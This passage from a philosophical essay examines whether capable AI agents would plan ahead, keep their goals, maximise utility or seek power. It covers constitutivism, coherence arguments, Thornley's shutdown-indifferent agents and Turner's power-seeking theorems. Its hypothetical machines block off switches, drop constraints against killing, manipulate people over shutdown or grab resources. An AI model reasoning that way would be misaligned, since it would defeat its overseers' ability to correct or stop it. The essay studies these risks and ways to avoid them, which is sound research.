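This is a promising answer to Sidgwick, but it applies only as far ahead as the agent plans. The baker has to care about the next hour, but her recipe doesn't require her to care how she will feel at seventy. Unity also doesn't require an agent to survive. A captain who stays at the wheel to keep her sinking ship steady while the passengers escape may carry out her plan perfectly and drown. Korsgaard requires an agent's acts to fit together over time, and this doesn't require any particular state of the world afterwards.

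David Velleman thinks the constitutive aim of agency is self-understanding. *Practical Reflection* (1989) begins with someone walking up Fifth Avenue who suddenly realises that he doesn't know what he is doing there, and stops. Velleman thinks that agents want to know what they are doing, and so tend to do what will make sense to them. This resembles the desire for a good story that Doody describes, except that Velleman makes the desire part of agency and Doody treats it as part of human psychology.

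An interest in understanding oneself can encourage long-term plans, since a morning's work is easier to make sense of if it contributes to something, but it doesn't require them. A man who has never planned ahead will find his behaviour perfectly intelligible if he doesn't plan ahead today. The modest version doesn't guarantee concern for the future either. An agent that takes means to its ends will think about next year if one of its ends concerns next year, but its only end might be to tell the truth now.

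### Shmagents

In *Agency, Shmagency* (2006), David Enoch objects that constitutivism can't show why anyone should care about the aims it discovers. Suppose Korsgaard is right that nobody counts as an agent without aiming to unify herself. Enoch imagines someone who replies that she is happy to be a "shmagent", who is very like an agent but lacks that aim, and who performs "shmactions" instead of actions. She asks what is wrong with that. She may not care that she isn't a real agent, just as someone who moves chess pieces for fun may not care that he isn't really playing chess.

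Constitutivists usually answer that agency, unlike chess, is inescapable. Luca Ferrero, in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency* (2009), points out that we can step away from a chess game to think about whether to go on playing, but that thinking about whether to be an agent is something we do as agents. Someone can stop being an agent by falling asleep or dying, but if she asks for a reason to be one, she is already using the capacities she claims to be questioning.

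Enoch argues in *Shmagency Revisited* (2011) that being unable to leave a game doesn't give us a reason to care about winning it. A prisoner whose guards make him play chess all day may still see no point in checkmate. Constitutivists can reply that the prisoner can complain from a standpoint outside chess, while nobody has a standpoint outside agency. The two sides disagree partly about whether it makes sense to demand reasons without such a standpoint.

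For claims about all possible minds, however, whether shmagents can exist matters more than whether they could justify themselves. Imagine a machine that predicts events, compares plans and carries out the best one, but has no interest in understanding itself or acting as a unified whole. A constitutivist might say that it doesn't strictly act, but it can still build a bridge or empty a bank account. Ferrero's reply is addressed to someone who asks whether to be an agent, and the machine may never ask, so the reply doesn't rule it out. To do that, we would need a separate argument that nothing could plan so well without the constitutive aim.

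### Whether an agent may drop its goal

Bostrom argues that an agent whose final goal extends some way into the future will often have an instrumental reason to survive, so that it can help achieve that goal. He doesn't assume that every agent values its own survival. The agent will usually have a similar reason to keep its goal. Bostrom considers keeping the goal even more basic than survival in a sense, since a software agent that can copy itself may not mind losing one copy as long as something continues to pursue its goals.

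Bostrom also allows exceptions. For example, an agent may do better by deleting part of its utility function if that part takes up a lot of memory and will almost certainly never affect a decision. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* describes a less qualified argument, which it attributes to the philosopher Totschnig. The argument concludes that a maximiser will never choose an action if it can foresee that the action would alter its utility function. "Never" is too strong if the alteration would serve the original function, as in Bostrom's example.

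Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that both versions misunderstand what instrumental rationality requires. They distinguish means-rationality, taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, choosing one's ends for good reasons. People who expect agents of very different kinds to keep their goals usually rely only on means-rationality, because they want their conclusion to hold whatever the goals are. According to Southan and colleagues, an agent can abandon a goal without violating means-rationality.

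Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She paints all day, doesn't press the button, and wakes up with no wish to finish. On the first day she has the goal, but she hasn't yet failed to finish the wall. On the second day she leaves it unfinished, but she no longer has the goal, so she isn't neglecting the means to anything she wants. The timing problem is that there seems to be no moment at which she both has the goal and fails to do what it requires.

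This fits a common view of means-rationality, known as the wide-scope view. If a woman intends to run a marathon but won't train, she must either train or give up the marathon to be consistent, and means-rationality doesn't require one over the other.

The obvious objection is that Marian makes a mistake on the first day, when she decides not to press the button. She still wants a blue wall, and she can see that she won't get one unless she keeps wanting it. Keeping the goal is therefore a necessary means to achieving it, and she fails to take that means while she still has the goal.

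Southan and colleagues call this the delay objection. They agree that it is normally irrational to deprive yourself now of something you will need later. For instance, Marian would be irrational to throw away her brushes. But they make an exception when what she will lack is the goal itself, because she will then never fail to achieve a goal while she still has it.

This probably does not justify the exception. Consider a dying woman who wants her niece to inherit her house, but who burns the only copy of her will. The niece will lose the house after the woman is dead and no longer has any goals. The woman too never fails to achieve a goal while she still has it, yet by burning the will she plainly failed to take the means to her end. Burning it was irrational because of what she wanted and knew at the time. Southan and colleagues could insist that a will is an ordinary means and that their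 exception covers only goals, but they would then need a different reason for the exception.

Whether an agent must care about its own future depends largely on what it wants. Parfit points out that some desires are conditional on their own persistence. I may want to swim when the moon rises, but only if I still feel like swimming by then. If I lose the desire, not swimming doesn't go against what I wanted. Parfit's youthful wish to be a poet wasn't conditional in this way. The timing problem is convincing for the swimmer, but much less so for someone who wants a wall to be blue whether or not she will still care about it.

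The same ambiguity appears in a case about cake. On Monday, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. She drops the goal that night and declines a slice on Tuesday. If her goal on Monday was that she never refuse a slice, dropping it leads to one failure and keeping it leads to none. Southan answers that Ronya fails by the old goal but never by a goal she has at the time, since she no longer has the old one on Tuesday. This is correct about Tuesday, but on Monday she has to choose whether to keep the goal, and the only standard she has then counts Tuesday's refusal as a failure.

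Another critic suspected that the paper was describing goals without desires. If a man tells his boss that finishing a report is his goal, but he has no inclination to see it finished, we would probably say it isn't his goal. Southan defines a goal as an end that an agent intends to bring about, and resists a more demanding definition because a superintelligent AI might not care about things in a human way. That is a good reason not to require human feelings, but the critic asked only for something that makes the agent choose what it expects will achieve the end. A machine can have that without feeling anything.

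### Agents that look only at the present

How an agent scores its options determines whether it will keep its goal. Suppose a machine makes 10 paperclips a day and will run for ten days. Today it can press a switch that won't interrupt its work but will make it want cakes from tomorrow. It would then bake 20 cakes a day and make no more paperclips.

| What the machine counts when it chooses | Leave the switch alone | Press the switch | Result |
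|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips made today | 10 | 10 | No preference |
| Paperclips made over the ten days | 100 | 10 | Keeps its goal |
| Each day's output of whatever it wants that day | 100 | 190 | Changes its goal |

An agent that measures each day's success by the goal it has that day has a reason to give itself the easiest goals it can find. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan, Daswani and Hutter, 2016) calls such agents "hedonistic" and proves that they will modify themselves. It also proves that an agent won't make a harmful change to its goal if it judges the future by its current utility function and takes into account how the change would affect its later actions. Both kinds of agent care about the future, but the first judges it by the goals it will have then and the second by the goal it has now.

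The machine that counts only today's paperclips is myopic, meaning it cares only about the immediate result of its present action. It has no instrumental reason to keep its goal, with or without the timing problem. The machine would press the switch if doing so also produced one extra paperclip today.

An agent doesn't have to look far ahead to behave differently. If the machine counted both today's and tomorrow's paperclips, it would score 20 by leaving the switch alone and 10 by pressing it. But it could still make some changes to its goal without lowering its score. Imagine a machine that wants to make paperclips without killing anyone, and plans to fetch wire today and make paperclips tomorrow. If killing people wouldn't yield any more paperclips tomorrow, the machine could edit its goal today to leave out the part about killing and lose nothing within the two days. Anything that happened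 after that wouldn't affect its score.

Several critics thought the timing problem applied only to myopic agents. Southan replied that it makes no difference how far ahead an agent looks, because his argument is about what rationality permits, not whether any agent will change its goal. He accepts that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it. On his view, the machine that counts paperclips over ten days may leave the switch alone, but pressing it would not be instrumentally irrational. That is hard to accept, since by its own count the machine would be choosing 10 paperclips over 100. Someone predicting what the machine will do can rely on how it scores its options without calling any choice irrational.

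The paper is more successful against the assumption that every agent with a goal must score its options this way. A weaker claim doesn't need that assumption to hold for every agent. One example is the bias towards keeping one's desires, which Gallow derives from decision theory in *Instrumental Divergence*. There may also be reasons to expect particular AIs to protect their goals. For instance, people often protect theirs, and some current AI systems seem to do the same. Southan finds this plausible, but points out that we can infer less from it about a mind very unlike those we know.

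He also thinks people may have a reason to keep their goals that comes from their own well-being, and that some machines would lack this reason. For example, a woman who would be less happy without her love of music has such a reason to protect it. An AI without well-being could lose a goal and be no worse off.

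## How narrow the class of utility maximisers is

Many arguments about AI assume that any sufficiently capable agent would be a utility maximiser. People usually support this with a coherence argument, which is that an agent will waste things it values unless it acts as if it were maximising some utility function. The argument is meant to apply whatever the agent wants. If it works, we can infer that an agent is a utility maximiser just from knowing that it is capable enough to avoid waste.

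### The customer who pays to go in a circle

A customer in a restaurant prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. He has a mushroom pizza and will pay a cent for any swap he likes. He pays a cent for pineapple, another for onion, and a third for mushroom. He now has the pizza he started with and three cents less, and his preferences give him no reason to stop. A series of trades like this is called a money pump.

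In Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), a customer with circular preferences among three pizza toppings pays a penny to swap his slice for another, then makes two free swaps that bring him back to the slice he started with. Yudkowsky calls this a dominated strategy, because keeping the original slice and the penny would have been strictly better. Any of the six possible rankings of the toppings would have saved him the penny, so the argument counts against circular preferences without favouring any topping.

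The essay treats this as one of many related results that together are meant to show that an agent that avoids dominated strategies acts as if it had consistent utilities and probabilities. An example with fruit shows where the utilities come from. Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples and another for 3. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, so if she likes apples at all, she would have been better off not trading. Her mistake was to buy oranges at 4 apples each and sell them for less. To be sure of avoiding such losses, she has to trade at consistent rates, such as 2 apples for an orange and half an apple for a plum. These rates work as a utility function. She can also use them to value a gamble that costs one apple and pays an orange if a coin lands heads and three plums if it lands tails. The gamble is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1.5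 = 1.75 apples, so she should take it.

Another example is Robert, a hospital administrator who wants only to save as many lives as he can with a fixed budget. If he spends $1,000,000 on a liver transplant that saves one child, and turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three people, he could save more lives by buying the machine instead. If he avoids every mistake of this kind, he will act roughly as if he put a single price on a life, say $500,000, even if he has no such number in mind and the idea would horrify him.

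Yudkowsky admits that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. He adds that a powerful machine would still look coherent to us if it went in circles only in ways too subtle for us to notice.

### What the customer has to care about

The argument assumes that the customer cares which pizza he ends up with, unlike the one who enjoys making the waiter run. Byrnes points out that the essay never states this assumption. The argument also assumes that the customer's tastes stay the same between swaps. A customer who prefers mushroom at noon and pineapple five minutes later has changed his mind, which is different from having circular preferences.

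Robert's example needs a similar assumption, and this time the essay states that Robert cares only about the number of lives saved. Yudkowsky took the dilemma from an experiment published in 2000, in which most subjects were angry with Robert for even considering whether to spend the money on the child. They seem to have objected to weighing a child's life against money, and not just to how many patients would survive. An administrator who shared their objection might refuse to move the money and lose nothing he cared about, although more patients would die. We might think this a terrible way to run a hospital, but we would be criticising what he wants, and coherence arguments were supposed to work whatever an agent wants.

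### How any behaviour maximises a utility function

Rohin Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, shows that the waiter example generalises to all behaviour. Take any policy π, which specifies an action for every situation the agent might reach. Give utility 1 to every history in which all the agent's actions are the ones π specifies, and 0 to every other history:

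U(*h*) = 1 if *a*ₜ = π(*s*₀, *a*₀, …, *s*ₜ) at every step *t*, and U(*h*) = 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows π is certain to get utility 1, because every history that could result fits π, even if chance affects which one occurs. An agent that departs from π with probability *d* has expected utility 1 − *d*. No policy can get utility above 1, so following π maximises expected utility.

The derivation uses no facts about π, so it works for any policy, including that of the customer who circles forever and that of the one who keeps his mushroom pizza. Shah's examples include a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always chooses the action starting with the letter "A".

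Shah gives a point for each action that fits the policy, instead of scoring the history as a whole. This can go wrong if an action might end the run early. Suppose a robot following π would walk off a ledge at the second of ten steps, ending the run. It would get 2 points for following π, but 9 if it departed from π at that step and followed it for the remaining eight. Scoring the whole history avoids this problem because a history with even one departure from π scores zero.

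If utility can rank histories in any way at all, we can read a utility function off whatever an agent does. That function can't explain the agent's behaviour, because it was derived from it, and calling the agent a utility maximiser doesn't rule out anything it might do.

The best-known theorem behind coherence arguments, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, is about preferences over "outcomes", but it doesn't specify what an outcome is. If outcomes are states of the world, the theorem can constrain behaviour, but we need a reason to think the agent's preferences are about states. If outcomes are histories, no behaviour can violate the theorem's axioms. A customer may seem to choose pineapple over mushroom and later mushroom over onion, but the mushroom pizza he gives up at noon and the one he buys at ten past belong to different histories. The theorem still limits what an agent could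 prefer among gambles on whole histories, such as a coin toss between two complete lives. But nobody can offer an agent that choice from outside its history, so its actions never reveal a violation.

Some people who find utility theory useful accept this. A commenter on the forum post *I'm no longer sure that I buy dutch book arguments* agreed that utility should depend on all of time rather than on the state at a single moment, and that it can then justify any behaviour, so for prediction we might do better to think about policies directly. On this view, utility functions may still be useful for expressing our own preferences.

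### Replies to Shah

Shah disputes that an intelligent agent must have goals. His twitching robot might contain a part that predicts the future very accurately and can work out how to bring about various outcomes, but has no effect on how the robot moves. Shah thinks such a robot is possible in principle and could reasonably count as intelligent. He agrees that nobody would build it, but we can't learn that from a theorem about preferences, because it is a fact about the people who build machines. He also expects a machine with an explicitly written utility function to pursue goals most of the time, because a function that someone can write down must be fairly simple.

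Warnings that a slightly wrong utility function would be disastrous also depend on the kind of function. Suppose a function gives 1 to some histories and 0 to others, and by mistake gives 1 to a history in which somebody stubs her toe. This slight error leads at worst to a sore toe. The warnings are more plausible for functions that get a broad concept wrong, such as what counts as a good life.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, disagrees with Shah. She argues that coherence constrains an agent's behaviour and its actual preferences taken together. A customer who wants a good pizza can't excuse his trades by pointing out that somebody else might have made them for fun. Once he notices the loss, he has a reason to sort out his preferences, and this pushes him towards pursuing outcomes consistently. This seems right for agents that already care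 about outcomes, but the twitching robot has no preferences that its twitching frustrates, so nothing pushes it to change.

Another reply is based on training. In reinforcement learning, a program gets a reward for good results, and developers adjust it to get more. A program that goes in circles will get less reward, so training should remove both the habit and any desire to do it. Natural selection does much the same to animals. This effect of training is a good reason to expect many AIs to act as if they had ranked desires.

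But the reply adds a premise to the coherence argument. An argument that capable agents will behave dangerously has to explain why they care about outcomes, and then why agents that care about outcomes will behave dangerously. Coherence arguments help only with the second step, so the reply relies on training to help with the first. The combined argument therefore covers only agents trained on their results, which may be most of the agents we are worried about, rather than every possible agent.

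### Between future states and histories

If utility depends only on the state of the world at the end, calling someone a utility maximiser does rule out some behaviour. If the end state consists only of the customer's pizza and his remaining money, no utility function that values money can make a round trip his best choice, because each one leaves him with the same pizza and three cents less. The same restriction excludes the hiker who wants to reach the summit on foot and the man who cares about keeping his promises whatever the consequences. Most people have some preferences about more than the end state, so few of us would qualify.

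The restriction disappears if the end state includes every trace of the past, such as the hiker's footprints or the waiter's sore feet. To get any predictions, we have to choose which details to leave out of the state.

There are classes in between. Suppose a diner gives each minute a score that depends on which pizza she has, and adds up the scores for the whole evening. She cares about the history, but only through this sum. If the scores never change and she dislikes spending money, she will never pay for a series of swaps that ends with the pizza she started with, because at least one swap in any such series gives her a pizza with the same score or a lower one. Byrnes counts an agent as having preferences over future states if it cares about the state of the world in the years 3000 and 4000, as long as neither date falls during the course of action.

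One can also require the utility function to be simple, on the grounds that training is unlikely to produce a very complicated one. In practice, this excludes an agent whose policy assigns an arbitrary action to every situation. If the agent receives one of two signals before each of 40 decisions, its policy has to cover about 2.2 trillion situations, and the matching utility function would have to store an action for each. The requirement doesn't exclude the twitching robot, because "always twitch" is a simple utility function.

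So the class of utility maximisers is narrow if utility ranks only coarsely described future states, but if utility can rank histories in any way, any behaviour maximises some utility function. It is a mistake to argue that every agent is a utility maximiser in the broad sense and then predict its behaviour as if it were one in the narrow sense. The proof by construction of the orthogonality thesis avoids this mistake because it needs only one possible agent for each goal.

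### What Yudkowsky meant by "consequentialism"

Byrnes uses "consequentialism" to mean having preferences over future states. In *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, his impression was that Yudkowsky expects powerful AIs to have only such preferences. In a 2025 exchange, a commenter told Byrnes that he had misread Yudkowsky, and that Yudkowsky's agents have preferences over the whole course of the universe. Papers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, support the commenter to some extent. One defines the agent's reward over histories, and another defines utility over a first action, an observation and a second action.

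Byrnes said he had already withdrawn the claim about Yudkowsky's views. He strongly expected Yudkowsky to agree, if asked, that utility maximisation by itself is an empty notion. But he also guessed, with low confidence, that Yudkowsky had not applied this to the rest of his thinking about AI risk. The pizza argument gives that guess some support, because it works only if the customer's preferences are about pizza. Whatever Yudkowsky had in mind, anyone who uses the argument has to add that assumption.

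Byrnes sees very good reasons to expect powerful AIs to act on preferences about the distant future, and criticises people who think we can build powerful AIs without such preferences. But he denies that an AI must have only preferences of this kind. He sketches an AI that scores each plan both on whether there will ultimately be lots of paperclips and on whether humans will remain in control, then combines the two scores. If it weights them equally, it will choose a plan that scores 6 for paperclips and 8 for control over one that scores 9 and 1.

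A preference for humans to remain in control can't be expressed as a ranking of end states, because an AI could take power now and hand it back much later. Byrnes thinks an AI that wanted both human control and paperclips would be able to plan far ahead and invent things, as people do with their own mixture of preferences. He also expects it to keep its concern for human control, since a plan to remove that concern would get a low score for control. He concedes that it would make fewer paperclips than an AI that cared only about paperclips.

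A commenter on the post saw a difficulty with specifying such preferences. Suppose that, among histories in which someone presses the off switch, an AI prefers those in which it turns off to those in which it stays on. It may also care whether anyone presses the switch, which would give it a reason to manipulate people into pressing it or leaving it alone. In the 2025 exchange, Byrnes agreed that he hadn't written down a utility function with the properties he wants. His proposal is a reply to people who think this line of research is doomed, and it may still fail for other reasons.

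### Preferences with gaps

Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) objects to coherence arguments even for agents that care about outcomes. Writers on AI risk often say that theorems show an agent will be liable to pursue dominated strategies unless we can represent it as maximising expected utility. Thornley checked the theorems they cite and found no such result.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that we can represent an agent as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. Their theorem does not involve dominated strategies. "Dutch book" arguments do involve guaranteed losses, but they restrict only an agent's beliefs. For example, someone who thinks a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads and a 70% chance of landing tails might pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar on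 heads and 70 cents for one worth a dollar on tails. She would spend $1.30 and get back exactly one dollar. The complete class theorem does concern dominated policies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

Completeness requires that, for any two options, an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Thornley argues that an agent might do neither. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer either pot if we add a dollar to it. But a woman choosing between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album may have no preference, and still have none if we add a dollar to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. If she has to choose, she can pick one arbitrarily without being indifferent.

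There is a money pump for agents with gaps. The woman can take the egg and a dollar, or go on to a second choice between the album and the egg alone. She doesn't prefer the egg and a dollar to the album, so she might go on. She doesn't prefer the album to the egg alone, so she might then take the egg, losing a dollar for nothing. But unlike the pizza customer, she can avoid this loss without going against any of her preferences. She can adopt a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down, so that if she refuses the egg and a dollar, she then takes the album.

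Thornley shows that this policy never makes her act against her preferences if her strict preferences are transitive, she knows what choices are coming, and she can predict what she will do. She would go on to a second choice only if at least one option there was no worse than the one she turned down. Suppose she turned down A and now faces B and C. The policy forbids B because it is worse than A, so she must take C. This would go against her preferences only if C were worse than B. But then C would also be worse than A, and she would never have gone on to a choice where both options were worse than A.

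The philosopher Johan Gustafsson (2022) gives money-pump arguments for all four axioms, but he assumes completeness when arguing for the other three. He also thinks it irrational to let preferences depend on the past, as the woman's policy seems to do. Thornley replies that designers of artificial agents need to know only whether an agent can make a plan and stick to it, and that it clearly can.

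No utility function over the three prizes fits the woman's preferences. Such a function would have to give the album the same utility as both the egg alone and the egg plus a dollar, while giving the egg plus a dollar more utility than the egg alone. Shah's construction still works for her because it lets utility depend on what she turned down earlier. So Thornley's result places her outside the class of utility maximisers only if utility depends solely on which prize she gets.

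In *Why Not Subagents?*, John Wentworth and David Lorell (2023) argue that agents with gaps in their preferences have a reason to fill them. They treat such an agent as a committee whose members each have a veto. For example, a couple might make a change only if both agree. One of two offers will arrive, with equal probability. The first would raise her utility by 3 and lower his by 1, and the second would raise his by 3 and lower hers by 1. If they wait to see which offer arrives, one of them will veto it and they will gain nothing. If they agree beforehand to accept either offer, each expects to gain 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1. From then on, they act as if they were maximising the sum of their utilities.

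This is a better argument than the money pump because it shows that a policy with vetoes can miss a gain even when nobody makes a mistake. But it applies to agents that can make binding agreements with themselves and know enough about the offers they may face. It gives these agents a reason to complete their preferences. It doesn't show that agents with incomplete preferences are impossible, or that they would always find a suitable agreement.

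### Agents that don't compare long and short lives

In 2025, Thornley proposed deliberately training agents to have gaps in their preferences, so that they have preferences only between trajectories of the same length (abbreviated to POST). A trajectory's length is how long the agent runs before shutdown. If an agent with complete preferences is indifferent between a short trajectory and a long one, a single extra paperclip in the long one will break the tie and may give the agent a reason to resist shutdown. An agent with a gap between the two trajectories will still have no preference between them after the paperclip is added.

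Thornley compares this to choosing ice cream. You might prefer mint with chocolate chips to plain mint, yet have no preference between pistachio and either of them. With ice cream, a big enough change creates a preference, and Thornley would choose the pistachio if someone put raisins in the mint. But a POST-agent has no preference between trajectories of different lengths, however much either one is improved or worsened.

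Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it would always choose it, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. This suggests that agents can be trained to lack preferences between trajectories of different lengths by lowering the reward for repeatedly choosing the same length, while preventing the agent from observing or remembering which lengths it chose before. Thornley and colleagues report that this works well in some simple reinforcement learning agents.

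Agents rarely know how long they will run before shutdown, since it might come at almost any time. Thornley therefore proves that POST, together with some other conditions, implies that an agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each length of time is. The result applies, for example, to a paperclip-making machine that can either work normally or use some of its wire to block its off switch.

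| Action | Paperclips if it stops early | Paperclips if it stops late | Chance of stopping early | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work normally | 10 | 100 | 50% | 55 |
| Block the switch | 9 | 99 | 1% | 98.1 |

An ordinary maximiser of expected paperclips will block the shutdown switch. Thornley's agent compares outcomes only when shutdown comes at the same time in each. Working normally makes one more paperclip than blocking the switch, whether shutdown comes early or late, so the agent leaves the switch alone. It acts like an ordinary maximiser that is certain it can't change its chances of being shut down.

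This agent plans ahead, cares about results and may want nothing but paperclips, yet it won't give up even one paperclip to avoid shutdown. If such an agent is possible, it is a counterexample to the claim that every capable agent with such a goal would resist shutdown. In practice it is less unusual than its definition suggests, because its preferences among the available actions are complete whenever every action leaves some chance of shutdown at each possible time. It differs from standard utility maximisers in how it treats the probability of shutdown, which is what its designer cares about.

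### Tests on language models

Researchers have also measured how coherent existing AI systems are. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked language models to choose between many pairs of described outcomes, and found that larger models chose more consistently, so a utility function fitted their choices better. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) separated models' errors into those that recur and those that vary between attempts at the same task. The varying errors made up a larger share of the total when models spent longer reasoning and acting, and in several settings this share was higher for larger models than for smaller ones. These findings are compatible, since a model could rank outcomes consistently when asked and still pursue them erratically over a long task. They are evidence about models built in broadly similar ways, mostly by training on human writing, and perhaps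 about the next models built like them. Even if every model tested were perfectly coherent, that wouldn't show that Shah's twitching robot is impossible, because nobody has tried to build one.

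## Claims about what most goals have in common

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that some things would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His examples are survival, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources.

Bostrom's argument about survival assumes that the agent's final goal "extends some way into the future". An agent that wants only to ring a bell this instant gains nothing by surviving after it rings.

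A commenter on *Is "VNM-agent" one of several options, for what minds can grow up into?* holds that instrumental convergence follows if an agent cares about what will happen in the future, at least when no other concern overrides this one. (A VNM-agent is one that satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.) A woman who wants a forest to outlive her has a reason to raise money for its protection. But if she also refuses to steal, she won't take money from an open safe, even to protect the forest.

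Something can also be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Gallow remarks that a billion dollars might help him achieve his ends, but that he is not at all likely to seek it because he values the money less than the time it would take to get. A superintelligent agent might get rich faster, but whether the time mattered to it would still depend on what it wanted.

A claim about "a wide range of goals" is a claim about most goals, so it requires a way of counting them. Researchers have usually either drawn an agent's utility function at random or counted every relabelling of the possible outcomes equally.

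### A fork and a dial

Suppose a machine starts at a fork in a corridor. It rolls left or right, then turns a dial up or down. On the left, it ends up in the garden whichever way it turns the dial. On the right, turning the dial up leads to the library and turning it down leads to the cellar.

The machine's utility function can rank the three outcomes in six ways without ties. The garden, the library and the cellar each come top in two of these rankings. If all six are equally likely, the probability that the machine's favourite outcome lies on the right is 4/6, or 2/3.

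The machine might instead care about what it does along the way. Its utility function then ranks four histories, two on each side, and the best one is on the right with probability 1/2.

| What the utility function ranks | Options on the left | Options on the right | Probability that the best is on the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | Garden | Library, cellar | 2/3 |
| Action histories | Left-up, left-down | Right-up, right-down | 1/2 |

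The two rows have the same corridor and the same skill at planning, and differ only in what the machine has preferences about. A utility function over histories ignores the dial on the left if it gives left-up and left-down the same number, but this almost never happens when we draw the four numbers independently from a continuous range.

We can also get the figure of 2/3 by counting. Three different utilities, say 10, 3 and 0, can be assigned to the garden, the library and the cellar in six ways. In four of them, the 10 goes to an outcome on the right. The same is true for any three different numbers, so most relabellings of any such utility function favour going right. A probability distribution is permutation-invariant if it makes all relabellings equally likely.

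The difference can be much larger than that between 2/3 and 1/2. Suppose a machine can switch itself off or stay on, and can then press one of two buttons at each of ten steps. While the machine is on, one button shows it a red light and the other a green light. Once it is off, it sees nothing. If it cares only about what it observes, switching off leaves one possible history and staying on leaves 2^10, or 1,024. If these histories are ranked at random, the probability that the top one requires staying on is 1,024/1,025, or about 99.9%.

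If the machine cares about its actions as well as its observations, and we count button presses after it has switched off, there are 1,024 histories on each side and the probability falls to 1/2. Alexander Turner, whose theorems on power-seeking are the best known in this area, later compared these two kinds of utility function and concluded that instrumental convergence does not exist for generic utility functions over histories of actions and observations. We therefore learn nothing about what such an agent will do from knowing that it is coherent. This fits the earlier derivation, which showed that any behaviour maximises some utility function over histories.

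But it is odd to count button presses by a machine that is switched off. If we count actions only while the machine is on, there is again one possible history after switching off, compared with 1,024 after staying on. So an agent that cares about its own actions can still have a statistical tendency to survive, if surviving lets it act more often.

### Optimal policies in a known environment

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves general results of this kind for Markov decision processes, which are environments with a finite number of states, where the chance of moving to each state depends only on the current state and the action taken. A reward function assigns a number to each state. The agent follows an optimal policy, which collects the greatest possible total reward. In that total, a reward *t* steps away is multiplied by γ^*t*, where the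 discount rate γ is between 0 and 1.

These agents value a history only for the rewards of the states they visit, and never value an action for its own sake. They also know their environment perfectly and never make a mistake. The paper leaves extending the results to policies learned by real systems for future work.

The central argument relies on relabelling. Suppose the right-hand part of the environment contains a copy of the left-hand part, plus something extra. If a reward function makes going left better, swapping the rewards of the left-hand states with those of their copies produces one that makes going right better. Every reward function that favours the left therefore has a partner that favours the right, but some that favour the right have no such partner. Many environments in which something can shut down or destroy the agent have this structure, because a dead end resembles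 a small piece of the world outside it. Turner and colleagues prove that in these environments most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options open.

This depends on how much the agent cares about the future, which is set by the discount rate γ. When γ is 0, the agent considers only the next state. If the rewards of different states are independent and follow the same distribution, each branch of the fork is then equally likely to be better, however many options lie beyond it. Suppose each branch of the corridor has its own reward, the machine stays forever in whichever room it reaches, and every reward is a random number between 0 and 1. The probability that going right is optimal is 1/2 when γ is 0 and rises towards 2/3 as γ approaches 1. A machine that cares about each turn of the dial is also as likely to go left as right, but for a different reason.

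The paper also defines a measure of power. Write V\*(*s*, γ) for the greatest total reward an agent can expect from state *s*, and R(*s*) for the reward of *s* itself. The agent's power in that state is

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

where E is the average over a distribution of reward functions. This is roughly the average reward per step that the agent could secure from *s* onwards. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state from which the agent can stay put or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. If the agent can visit the other state only every second step, its power is in between, at about 0.61 when γ is 1/2.

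These numbers depend on the distribution. If we were certain that the agent wanted only to be in the dead end, the dead end would have the most power of any state. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, and claim only that for most distributions the state with more options has at least as much power. "Most" again refers to relabellings. This avoids choosing one distribution over all possible goals, but it still gives equal weight to a goal and every relabelled version of it. An engineer may choose one of those versions deliberately, for example by rewarding a machine for shutting down when asked.

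### Desires about whole worlds

Gallow allows an agent to care about anything, including its own acts. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires assign a number to each complete way the world could go. In what he calls a grand-world decision, each of these ways includes which act Sia chose, so two different acts never lead to the same world. He thinks such decisions are the relevant ones because real agents face them. If Sia wants to calculate the digits of pi, for instance, we shouldn't assume she is willing to pause to seize resources.

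Gallow thinks it fair to ask why an intelligent agent must have desires, but grants for the sake of argument that Sia has some. He also assumes that she maximises expected utility. We then draw her desires at random under three conditions:

- We expect every world to satisfy her equally well on average.
- She is as likely to value a world at some amount above that average as at the same amount below it.
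- Learning how much she values some worlds tells us nothing about how much she values others.

Under these conditions, for any two acts, Sia is exactly as likely to prefer the first to the second as the reverse. In a single decision between two options, we can't predict which she will choose, even if one would make her rich. With three or more options, or with several decisions in a row, Gallow finds three biases.

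If Sia's desires for each world follow the same normal distribution, she is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. Suppose act A leads to a certain world, while acts B and C are each a coin toss between two other worlds. The expected utility of a coin toss is the average of two draws from the distribution, which tends to be closer to the mean than a single draw. A coin toss is therefore less likely than A to be the best option or the worst. Sia will choose A with a probability of about 37%, and B and C with about 32% each. In Gallow's own illustration, the three probabilities are 38%, 33% and 29%. He also proves that in a grand-world decision with *n* options, each has a probability of at least 1/2^(*n*−1), so with three options none falls below 25%.

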